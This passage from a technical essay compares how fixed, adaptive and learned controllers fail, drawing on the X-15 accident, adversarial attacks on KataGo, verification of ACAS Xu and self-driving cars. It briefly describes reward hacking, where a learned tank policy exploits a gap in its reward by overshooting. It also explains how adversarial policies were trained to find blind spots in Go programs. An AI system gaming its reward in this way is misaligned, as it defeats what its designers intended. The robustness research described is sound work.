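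The controller also made some failures and changes in flight harder for pilots to notice. When one channel failed, the other raised its gain to compensate, and maintenance technicians, not pilots, discovered eight of the electronic failures. Pilots also lost familiar cues, because the nose no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed and the aircraft felt solid until the pilot lost control. Thompson and Welsh attribute this loss of cues to the way the controller held a commanded turning rate, which a fixed-gain system can also do.

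### How the gain went wrong

The gain changer was designed on the assumption that any oscillation in its frequency band came from the servo loop. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements also contained those frequencies and drove the gain too low. This was usually harmless, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain.

The opposite error, too high a gain, was dangerous. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the filter was meant to detect. The gain then rose past its critical value and the servo loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the tail was moving as fast as its actuators allowed, 26 degrees per second, and then sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in pitch also removed control in roll. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly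 became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. Engineers had already seen the underlying problem on the ground simulator.

Such oscillations also occurred with fixed gains. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reports a residual oscillation, mainly in roll, during the first 45 X-15 flights, when high air pressure coincided with a high damper setting. However, a pilot with a fixed-gain damper could still know which gain was in use.

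### The flight of 15 November 1967

On its 65th flight, X-15-3 carried a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod. Nobody had operated the probe on a high-altitude flight before. The clock times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr, and the explanation of what the controller was doing comes from Thompson and Welsh.

- **10:30:07.** The B-52 released the aircraft, and Major Michael Adams ignited the rocket.
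- **10:31:07.** At about 27 kilometres, the probe's motor began arcing and put noise into the electrical system for almost three minutes. The noise repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gains down.
- **10:31:28.** Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments.
- **10:31:40.** He rocked the wings as planned but exceeded the specified bank angles, and the aircraft began a slow drift in yaw to the right.
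- **10:32:51.** The aircraft passed its peak, at about 80 kilometres.
- **10:33:05.** Adams switched to manual control of the small rocket jets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail. He apparently misread his attitude display and turned the aircraft further off its heading.
- **10:34:01.** He reported a spin. The aircraft was travelling at nearly five times the speed of sound.
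- **10:34:30.** The spin stopped after three turns, leaving the aircraft in an inverted dive.
- **10:34:37.** The tail surfaces began swinging through 20 degrees at their maximum speed.
- **10:34:54.** The aircraft began to break up. Adams died.

Low gain would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere. At altitude it also switched off the automatic jets, because the designers had used the gain to indicate how thin the air was. The jets armed when the average gain rose above 90 percent of its maximum and disarmed when it fell below 60 percent. The noise kept them disarmed for most of the ballistic part of the flight, and there was no light to show the pilot this. The aircraft still responded whenever he had to make a planned manoeuvre, because the jets happened to have just rearmed. If they had been working later, they would have resisted the turn away from the flight path.

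In the spin, the gains failed in the other direction and all went to maximum, because large commands and fast rotation masked the signal that normally reduced them. The tail became far more powerful as the aircraft fell into denser air, but the oscillation in the servo loop prevented the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain. Adams did not lower it by hand, and again he had no indication of the problem.

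Engineers already knew that large commands could saturate the servo. During development they had also seen sharp stick movements lower the gain enough to switch off the jets, so they had added a filter and changed the switching logic. In 1967 a different source, a motor in an experiment, caused the same loss of gain. Engineers had thus identified most of the failure modes, but not the triggering condition or the combination. Thompson and Welsh conclude that the system "functioned as designed" and that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions.

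### Two accounts of the cause

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight using models of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, departed from its path near the peak and entered a spin, and the gain system went into a sustained oscillation. On their account, the fault took the aircraft too far from the dynamics its controller was designed for, and adjusting the gains could not compensate.

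The sequence resembles the accident, but the assumed fault is doubtful. Dydek and colleagues write that no recorded flight data were available, and they worked from the radio transcript. But Thompson and Welsh had published a recorded time history in 1970. In their account, noise lowered the gains and disarmed the jets, and they do not mention a crippled tail surface. The simulated aircraft steers with its tail surfaces and rudder and has no jets. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rock, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin.

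Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, also explains that the model omits the MH-96's notch filter, a circuit that blocked signals near the tail structure's resonant frequency. During development, NASA found that the filter's delay caused sustained oscillations, and engineers had to lower the whole range of gains to get an acceptable compromise. A simulation without the filter can still oscillate, but perhaps for a different reason.

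Barshi and colleagues assign the blame differently. Their two causal factors are that management had not required environmental testing of the probe before installation, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams when signs of trouble appeared. Controllers had seen erratic data from the first minute, yet at 10:33:25 they told him he was in "real good shape". The team thinks the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. They list the MH-96 as a contributing factor because it was known to oscillate near maximum gain and because it let an internal failure interfere with the pilot's control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise stress failures of electrical power and instruments alongside the flight controls.

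This account fits the recorded flight better, but it still implicates the adaptive controller. The same team attributes the structural loads that destroyed the aircraft to oscillations the MH-96 induced, and says Adams could probably have prevented them by disengaging it when he took manual control. Both groups include researchers who develop adaptive controllers, so neither is disinterested. Thompson and Welsh had taken an intermediate position in 1970. They concluded that an electric stick, faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have avoided the final oscillation, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to cope with such practical limits.

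*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One death in 65 flights of one aircraft is too little data to estimate a failure rate.

### A proof about a simplified plant

The X-15 accident has too many causes to isolate what adaptation contributed. In the 1980s the control engineer Charles Rohrs and colleagues devised an example small enough to work by hand. The designer believes the plant is

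2 / (s + 1),

where *s* stands for differentiation with respect to time. Written out, the output *y* responds to the input *u* by dy/dt = −y + 2u. If the controller feeds back u = −k·y, then dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)·y, which dies away for any positive gain *k*. On this model, no gain is too high.

The real plant also contains a fast component,

229 / (s² + 30s + 229),

which might represent the motor that moves a valve. It passes slow signals almost unchanged and settles in a fraction of a second, so a designer could reasonably leave it out. With both components in the loop, the behaviour depends on the roots of

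(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458k = s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k.

For a cubic with positive coefficients, every disturbance dies away only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last term. Here that means 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, or k < 17.03. At the limit, the loop oscillates at √259, or about 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the part the designer modelled delays the signal by about 86 degrees and the omitted part delays it by about 94. The total delay is half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error.

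The designer wants the output to follow a reference model, 3/(s + 3), which reacts three times as fast as the plant. The controller uses u = k_r·r − k·y, where *r* is the set point. If the plant were as simple as the designer believes, k_r = 1.5 and k = 1 would match the reference exactly, and *k* would be safely below 17. The controller isn't told these values. It adjusts both gains from the error *e* between the output and the reference model's output:

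dk/dt = γ·y·e and dk_r/dt = −γ·r·e,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. A Lyapunov function of the kind used earlier for the tank proves that this works on the simplified plant. Take

V = e²/2 + [(k − 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)²] / γ.

Substituting the equations gives dV/dt = −3e², which is never positive. The gains stay bounded from any starting point, and for a bounded set point the error tends to zero.

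Now let the rule run on the real plant, with a constant set point of 1 and a sensor ripple of amplitude 0.1 at 16.1 radians per second. The reading and the error both contain the ripple, so their product contains the ripple squared. A square is never negative and does not average out over a cycle, so *k* creeps upward. The other gain rises with it and keeps the average output close to the set point. Averaged over a cycle, *k* grows at about γA²/4, where *A* is the ripple in the reading. Feedback near the critical frequency also amplifies the ripple, to 0.1/(1 − k/17), so the drift speeds up. With γ = 1, the approximate course is:

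| Gain *k* | Time | Ripple in the reading | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 18 minutes | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 29 minutes | 0.24 | 1.5% |
| 17 | About 32 minutes | Grows without limit | Control lost |

An operator would see the output on target, with a slightly noisy reading, for nearly half an hour. A ripple in the command can have the same effect even with a perfect sensor. At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant's output moves opposite to its input, so raising the command gain increases the error that the rule is meant to reduce.

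The proof is correct, but it assumes a plant without the fast component and a sensor without ripple. Neither omission looks important at design time, and a controller with a fixed gain of 1 would have tolerated both indefinitely. The adaptive controller failed because it moved the gain into a range where the small modelling error mattered. Something similar happened on the X-15, where the rule raised the gain when it detected no oscillation, although large signals could hide one.

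### Repairs and what they cost

Control theorists responded by restricting adaptation. Each of their main fixes stops the drift in the example but also removes some of the freedom that made adaptation attractive.

A *dead zone* switches adaptation off while the error is small. If the gains freeze whenever the error is below 0.12, the initial ripple of 0.11 never changes them. But the designer needs a reliable estimate of the largest ripple, and the controller will not correct any genuine error below 0.12.

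A *parameter bound* keeps gains within a stated range. Capping *k* at 8.5 leaves a factor of two before instability. But if wear cuts the plant's response to a tenth, from 2/(s + 1) to 0.2/(s + 1), matching the reference model takes a gain of 10. That gain would be safe, because the stability limit has risen to 170, but the cap rules it out. The MH-96 had the opposite problem. Its gain was capped, but the critical gain varied with air pressure, and in the final dive the cap was far too high.

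A *leakage* term steadily pulls the gains back towards their design values. Adding −0.01·(k − 1) to the rule for *k*, and the equivalent term for k_r, makes *k* settle near 1.3 in the example. However, the controller loses part of its adaptation during quiet periods, and if the plant has permanently changed, some error must remain to hold the gains away from their design values.

*Gain scheduling* sets the controller's gain according to measured conditions such as speed and altitude. Engineers calculate a suitable gain for each condition in advance. If they also use adaptation, it corrects the remaining error. Thompson and Welsh recommended a simple schedule wherever one fixed gain would not be enough. Unlike the MH-96, a scheduled controller needs air data, and its designers must know how the aircraft behaves at each point in the table. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*,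 Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combine a schedule with adaptation and prove that the system's motions stay bounded if the commands change slowly enough.

Dydek and colleagues used several of these repairs in a replacement for the MH-96. Their controller has a scheduled baseline, adaptive parameters with an upper bound, and a correction that stops the rule from adapting to errors caused by saturated actuators. In simulation it completed the flight despite the 80 percent loss of one tail surface. They conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, "without a single exception". A simulation of one fault, probably not the one that occurred, cannot support that conclusion. Dydek is more careful about the proof in the thesis, where stability holds for a linear plant under any partial loss of control effectiveness, but not for the full simulated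 aircraft.

NASA restricted adaptation much more tightly on the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket for crewed missions. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes a conventional scheduled controller with an adaptive multiplier that can adjust its output. The multiplier normally stays near 1. It rises if the rocket responds too sluggishly and falls if fast oscillations appear in the commands, while a leakage term draws it back to 1. It can only vary between 0.5 and 2, a range that corresponds to the margin engineers already require of fixed controllers. Orr and VanZwieten describe a launch-vehicle gain law of this type as similar to the X-15's.

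NASA checked the controller extensively, even though it could adjust only one number within a fourfold range. NASA flew the software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow response over more than a hundred trajectories. Engineers then applied several kinds of stability analysis. The Lyapunov proof required changes to the design and covers only the leakage term and the part of the rule that raises the gain, not the part that lowers the gain when oscillations appear, which was the MH-96's task. Ordinary random simulations hardly exercised the adaptation because the conventional controller coped by itself, so the team also wrote a large set of extreme cases. VanZwieten and colleagues write of this set, "Failure scenarios could exist that have not been identified."

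The premise about unlisted failures is partly right for adaptive controllers. Trouble came from things the designers' models left out, such as actuator limits, fast dynamics and noise from an experiment in a wing pod. Once engineers understood the mechanism, they could limit most of its effects without foreseeing every trigger, because the adaptation acted through a few quantities with known meanings. VanZwieten's team could calculate the rocket's stability at every multiplier from 0.5 to 2. An engineer cannot run the same check over the thousands of weights in a neural network, and no weight has an obvious safe range.

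## How learned policies produce failures nobody listed

The thousands or millions of weights in a neural network jointly determine its response to each input, and training adjusts them all to improve a single score, the network's average performance across the training situations. That score does not measure how the network gets its answers or what it will do in other situations.

### What the training score leaves open

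Training data never cover every situation, so a network has to fill gaps. According to the National Academies committee, safety then depends on the network responding smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. Outside the range of its examples, the network has to extrapolate. Many learned controllers consist of *ReLU* units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far enough outside the training range, the output of a network of such units follows a straight line. If the tank network were trained on levels from 10 to 40 centimetres, it would still return a pump voltage at 60, even though its training would have included no examples near that level.

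Training can make a policy worse in rare situations even when the data include them. Suppose a blocked outlet accounts for one training moment in 1,000. A change of weights that lowers the squared error by 0.1 in ordinary operation and raises it by 90 during a blockage still lowers the average, because 0.999 × 0.1 is more than 0.001 × 90. A squared error of 90 square centimetres means the level is about 9.5 centimetres off target. If blockages later become common, the average error rises sharply, although the network has not changed.

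A network can also score well by relying on an accidental cue. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already thought cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis well until the network had to work without a doctor. A controller could make the same mistake. For example, a network might learn to control a tank by copying operators' logs, in which a lamp lights whenever an operator opens the emergency drain. The network may learn to open the drain only when the lamp is on. It would then keep the drain shut when no operator is present, because the lamp would never light.

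Sometimes the data contain no misleading cue but still don't show which solution is right. One controller for the tank might set a constant valve opening, calculated so that inflow equals outflow at 30 centimetres. Another might add a correction based on the accumulated error. Both settle at exactly 30 centimetres on the training tank. If the hole in the real tank is 10 percent larger, the first controller lets the level fall to 30/1.1², or 24.8 centimetres, while the second brings it back to 30. Measuring the settled level on the training tank cannot reveal this difference. The first network for the Uppsala rig, which trained on a single simulated tank, ignored the accumulated error for much the same reason.

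D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. To measure how much such models differ on other data, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pretrained network, varying only the seed and the starting values for the final round of training. They tested every copy on the standard ImageNet test and several harder ones. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

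| Model | Ordinary test | Pixelated images | Altered contrast | Objects in unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted images. Even copies with similar total scores made different mistakes. Two ResNet copies disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary test images and on 51 percent of the images with unusual settings.

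The same thing happened with a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten copies differed only in their random starting values for the final round of training. Their ability to separate diseased from healthy eyes varied more from copy to copy on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on images from familiar types. The probabilities given by two of the copies were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

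These experiments used images, not controllers, and applied the corruptions at their greatest strength. But changing the seed produces only some of the equally good models, so the true spread is probably wider. Two products with the same design, data and test results may have different failure modes, so what a safety engineer learns from one does not fully apply to the other. In 2025 the National Academies committee said engineers still needed better test data and better tools for explaining a network's output before they could reliably rule out accidental cues. Disagreement between copies can help engineers because it often indicates that an input is unfamiliar.

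### Failures that appear once the policy acts

Unlike an image classifier, a controller that makes a mistake changes what its sensors measure next, so one mistake can lead to another. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, names compounding errors among the main problems that robots face after leaving the laboratory.

Consider a car whose network learned by copying careful drivers. The recordings contain almost no examples of a car near the edge of its lane, so one small steering error can take the network to a place where it has little to copy. Suppose it errs with probability 0.001 at each step, and that after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

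0.001 · (1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ 0.001 · T² / 2.

For 100 steps this comes to about 5, compared with 0.1 if each error stayed isolated. That is the worst case, since feedback can also shrink errors, and engineers can add recordings of recoveries so that the network learns to steer back.

Compounding also hides the cause of a failure. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a car may already be going too fast to stop by the time it nears an obstacle. An investigator who looks only at the last action would find hard braking, which was correct.

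A reward can leave out something its designers took for granted. On the Uppsala rig, the reward was the negative squared error, so a level five centimetres too high was penalised as much as one five centimetres too low. If the tank held acid and the rim stood five centimetres above the set point, only the high level would be a hazard, but a policy that reached the set point faster by occasionally overshooting could still earn a higher reward. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy exploits such an omission. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of problem among the reasons for giving robots formal specifications as well as rewards.

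A natural safeguard is a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input doesn't resemble the training data. It compares the network's internal representation of the new input with those of familiar ones. This can fail, according to the National Academies committee, because networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. For example, a robot mower that had learned to separate lawn from obstacles by height alone would represent a hedgehog lying in the grass as lawn, so the detector would raise no alarm. Engineers can test a detector by holding back some unusual objects from training and counting how many it catches, but the result applies only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will meet in use, and nobody can check that beforehand.

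Retraining a network to fix a known failure can create another, because the same weights affect its output in many situations. An engineer can change a lookup table's entry for one level without affecting the others. But if a network multiplies the level reading by a weight, raising that weight by 0.1 to correct the output at 10 centimetres adds 1 unit there and 4 units at 40 centimetres. Further training can compensate by adjusting other weights, but only at levels that appear in the retraining data. After every retraining, the team has to check the repair and repeat the old tests.

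### Listing failures by part and by effect

FMEA does not work well on such a component because it relies on each part having a distinct function that can fail. A unit in the middle of a network has no such function. It contributes a little to the pump voltage at many levels, so an analyst who imagines it stuck at zero learns only that the voltage would change slightly in many situations.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, propose to classify failures by their effect. They classify each hazardous output by whether it was *accurate*, meaning close to the true answer or to the action with the highest reward, and whether it was *expected*, meaning the sort of behaviour the team had required and observed before release. Combining the two criteria gives four *hazard contribution modes*, shown here with their examples.

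| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from old lane markings that no longer apply, and follows them. | Sensor errors make the lane edges appear farther away than they are, and a routine correction takes the car out of its lane. |
| Unexpected | A drone turns left to avoid an aircraft approaching head-on, which its reward favours, while the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right. | A network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake. |

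The left-hand column is the most useful part of the scheme. A team that searches only for errors would overlook the drone, because it has learned a legitimate manoeuvre and carries it out perfectly. But if the other pilot follows the rules and turns right, both aircraft move to the same side.

Smith and colleagues expect prevention to handle much of the expected row, for instance by adding known hazards to the training data and the reward. For the unexpected row, they rely more on detecting and overriding bad outputs during use. But an engineer can learn very little from "unexpected with error" about when to expect trouble, because the scheme lists consequences and not the conditions that trigger them. Smith and colleagues present it as a guide to thinking, to use alongside FMEA, and do not claim that it covers every cause or the interactions between components.

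### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides some of the clearest evidence that a very capable policy can still fail in ways nobody listed. Players place stones to surround territory, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines.

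Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. The first one learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

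The researchers then added a fixed rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this protected version. They then trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness: it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version when KataGo used no search, and 95.7 percent at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above the best human level. Even at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games against KataGo without the rule.

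The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

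KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions containing rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested this defence and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network architecture with a vision transformer, which handles distant parts of the board differently.

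| Defence | Against the attack it was built for | Against a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on passing | Adversary won 0 of 1,000 games | Ring attack won 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Hand-made ring positions | Original ring adversary never won | Larger rings won 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Known adversaries won a few percent of games | A new ring attack won 81% at 512 visits |
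| Vision transformer | Not built for a particular attack | Ring attacks still beat it |

The new attack on the nine-round defender took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train that defender. To a human, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

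After retraining, each defender still beat the previous adversaries because its training data included games from all the earlier rounds. But the examples did not teach KataGo the general idea of a ring. The fixed rule on passing worked completely because the researchers could define premature passing exactly.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. They found a clear difference in a few groups of units in the twenty-sixth layer. So engineers can sometimes connect a failure to part of a network, though in this case the researchers had to know about the failure first.

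The Go results show that years of excellent play against ordinary opponents did not reveal a failure simple enough for a person to learn and repeat. They do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the adversaries found the weakness by searching for it deliberately through a huge number of games. The ordinary operation of a chemical plant does not include a search for its controller's worst input, although a saboteur might attempt one.

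The weakness has persisted through several generations of the program. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with. KataGo has also released new transformer networks, and the analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. Stronger play alone is weak evidence that the weakness is fixed, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained reached professional level and still lost to circular groups.

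### ACAS Xu and what a proof covers

*Formal verification* is meant to remove this problem by proving a statement about every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. Its best-known test case in learned control is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. In 2016, Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues showed that neural networks could approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. The version researchers usually study has 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and selects either no turn or a weak or strong turn to one side.

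Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to check. Within one pattern, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that considers both states of a unit only when necessary. They checked, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They proved several such properties, ran out of time on some, and found inputs that violated others. Current tools can prove or disprove most of these properties within minutes.

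Each of these properties concerned a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them, with the aircraft moving in between. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks and the aircraft together. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result does not show that the finished system is unsafe, but it does show that engineers can prove a set of properties about a system without proving that it does its job, which here is preventing collisions.

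Proofs about the whole loop follow sets of possible states instead of single ones. Take the tank with a frozen network, and suppose an analyst can bound the change in level during one control step:

- between 31 and 32 centimetres, the level falls by 0.1 to 0.4;
- between 29 and 31 centimetres, it moves by at most 0.5 in either direction;
- between 28 and 29 centimetres, it rises by 0.1 to 0.4.

After one step, these three ranges become 30.6 to 31.9, 28.5 to 31.5 and 28.1 to 29.4. All three lie between 28 and 32, so the analyst has proved, without knowing what any weight means, that a level that starts in that band will still be there after any number of steps.

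In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do this for more complicated machines. They prove that every path from a set of starting states reaches a goal and avoids all unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. Their method works forwards from the starting states and backwards from the goal and the unsafe states. It covers fully connected ReLU networks and allows for disturbances up to a stated size.

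The controllers in such proofs are still small. Typical test problems have between two and a dozen state variables and networks of at most a few hundred units. Dividing each variable into 100 slices gives 10,000 cells for two variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. Methods that avoid a fixed grid do better, but the more precise they are, the worse they scale. Tools that check a single pass through a network, without feedback, can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but they mostly prove only that tiny changes to the pixels of a given picture do not change its label.

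Verification can also guide repairs. Kresse and colleagues work with controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell. When the analysis finds a path to an unsafe state, their method searches backwards for the latest point at which another action would have avoided it. The method then changes the action in only the relevant cells and repeats the analysis from the first affected step. The network is exactly equivalent to a logic circuit, so engineers can patch the circuit and avoid the side effects of retraining. The method repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks, for cruise control, docking and driving. It does not apply directly to an ordinary network, and it returns "unknown" when it cannot find a repair. A controller that fails certification may still be safe, because the analysis overestimates the set of states the machine can reach.

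Verification is a good reply for a small controller with a well-understood plant and a few clearly stated hazards. A learned tank controller with a proof like the one above is better supported than a hand-written program that engineers have only tested. But like the earlier Lyapunov proofs, this one holds only for the stated property and the modelled plant. A clogged outlet, for instance, could keep the level from falling when it is between 31 and 32 centimetres. A proof that the level stays in its band also doesn't cover how fast the pump wears out.

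Proof is harder for systems that use cameras, because engineers must first state the property formally. They can write "the level stays below 32 centimetres" as a formula, but the National Academies committee sees no clear way to state that an image contains a car. Teams therefore have to rely largely on testing for networks that interpret images. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish proof from *falsification*, the search for an input that breaks a requirement. Falsification is good at finding faults, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

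### Kinds of failure and instances

Engineers can also reply that they only need to foresee the kinds of failure, not each one. They already know that networks misjudge unfamiliar inputs, rely on accidental cues and exploit gaps in a reward, so on this view learned policies do fail in ways that have been listed.

Knowing the kind of failure helps only if an engineer can act on it. An engineer told that a policy "misjudges an unfamiliar input" still does not know which inputs to test or which alarm to fit. The ring weakness in Go can be described far more precisely, but KataGo's developers could not remove it by training on examples.

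Listing failures by effect works better where the controller has few outputs. The tank controller's only output is the pump voltage, and a high-level switch guards against overfilling whatever the cause. In a simple plant, good switches might therefore stop 70 percent of unlisted failures, the break-even point in the earlier worked example.

A car's outputs are also few, but the harm they do depends on who is nearby. A safeguard has to detect where a cyclist is, which may require another learned network. The premise that learned replacements fail in unlisted ways therefore holds best for policies that use cameras to interpret open surroundings, and least well for a small controller on a closed process, where engineers can list every harmful output and may be able to prove that the network never produces one.

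## What changed when driving was handed to learned software

Learned policies have gone further into open surroundings in driving than in almost any other field. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has replaced the human driver, while Tesla has replaced driving code that its engineers wrote by hand and still has a human supervising from behind the wheel. Of the two, only Tesla has replaced a fixed mechanism with a learned policy, but Waymo publishes far more about how its cars perform.

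### What each company replaced

Waymo's cars use detailed maps, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo said in December 2025 that learned models identify objects, predict where other road users will go and propose a path for the car, while a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. It did not specify how much of that layer its engineers wrote by hand. According to Waymo's recall filings, staff decide on which roads and in what weather the cars may drive, and they can change those limits within a day. Remote workers also answer questions that the cars send them.

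Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Before version 12, neural networks interpreted the camera images, and mostly hand-written code then decided how to steer, brake and accelerate. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a single *end-to-end* network trained on millions of video clips replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code", according to Tesla's release notes. Training such a network adjusts the whole chain from camera image to driving decision at once. The change applied first to city streets and later to freeways.

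| | Waymo | Tesla FSD from version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software replaced | A human driver | Hand-written code for choosing the car's path and speed |
| Human backup | Remote staff who answer questions | A driver who must watch the road |
| Learned parts | Perception, prediction and proposed paths | The chain from camera image to driving decision |
| Fixed parts | Permitted roads and weather, maps, some share of the onboard checks | Little disclosed |

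Waymo's results therefore compare its software with people, not with a hand-written program using the same sensors.

### Where hand-written rules run out

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. The design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Once the software detected an emergency, another rule delayed hard braking by one second to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The person employed to supervise the car was looking at a phone.

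The perception system produced the unstable labels, so rules were not the only cause. But programmers had chosen to discard the old positions, leave out jaywalkers and delay braking. Although each choice can be defended on its own, together they left the car without a response to a person crossing a road, one of the most common hazards in driving.

Rules also interact with each other. If a programmer describes a street by 30 yes-or-no features, such as rain, a parked van, a dead traffic light or a police officer in the road, there are 435 pairs of features, 4,060 triples, and more than a billion combinations in all. A careful team can review the pairs, but for larger combinations it has to rank its rules to settle conflicts, and the ranking may be wrong for a combination that nobody considered.

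A learned policy doesn't need a separate rule for each combination of circumstances. If its training examples include thousands of drivers edging round delivery vans, in rain and in sunshine, it can respond reasonably to a van and a puddle that never appeared together in the data. Nobody has written dependable rules for some other parts of driving, such as judging from a camera image whether a police officer is waving the car on or signalling it to stay put. Even a program with hand-written driving decisions therefore depends on learned perception. Since a completely fixed driver wasn't available, Tesla's choice was whether to learn the decisions as well.

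This is a strong argument against the premise that fixed mechanisms fail in listed ways, at least on public roads. In the earlier worked example, the fixed controller lost its advantage once about 18 percent of its failures were unlisted. Nobody has measured that share for hand-written driving code, but it is unlikely to be small, because the program has to work on any street.

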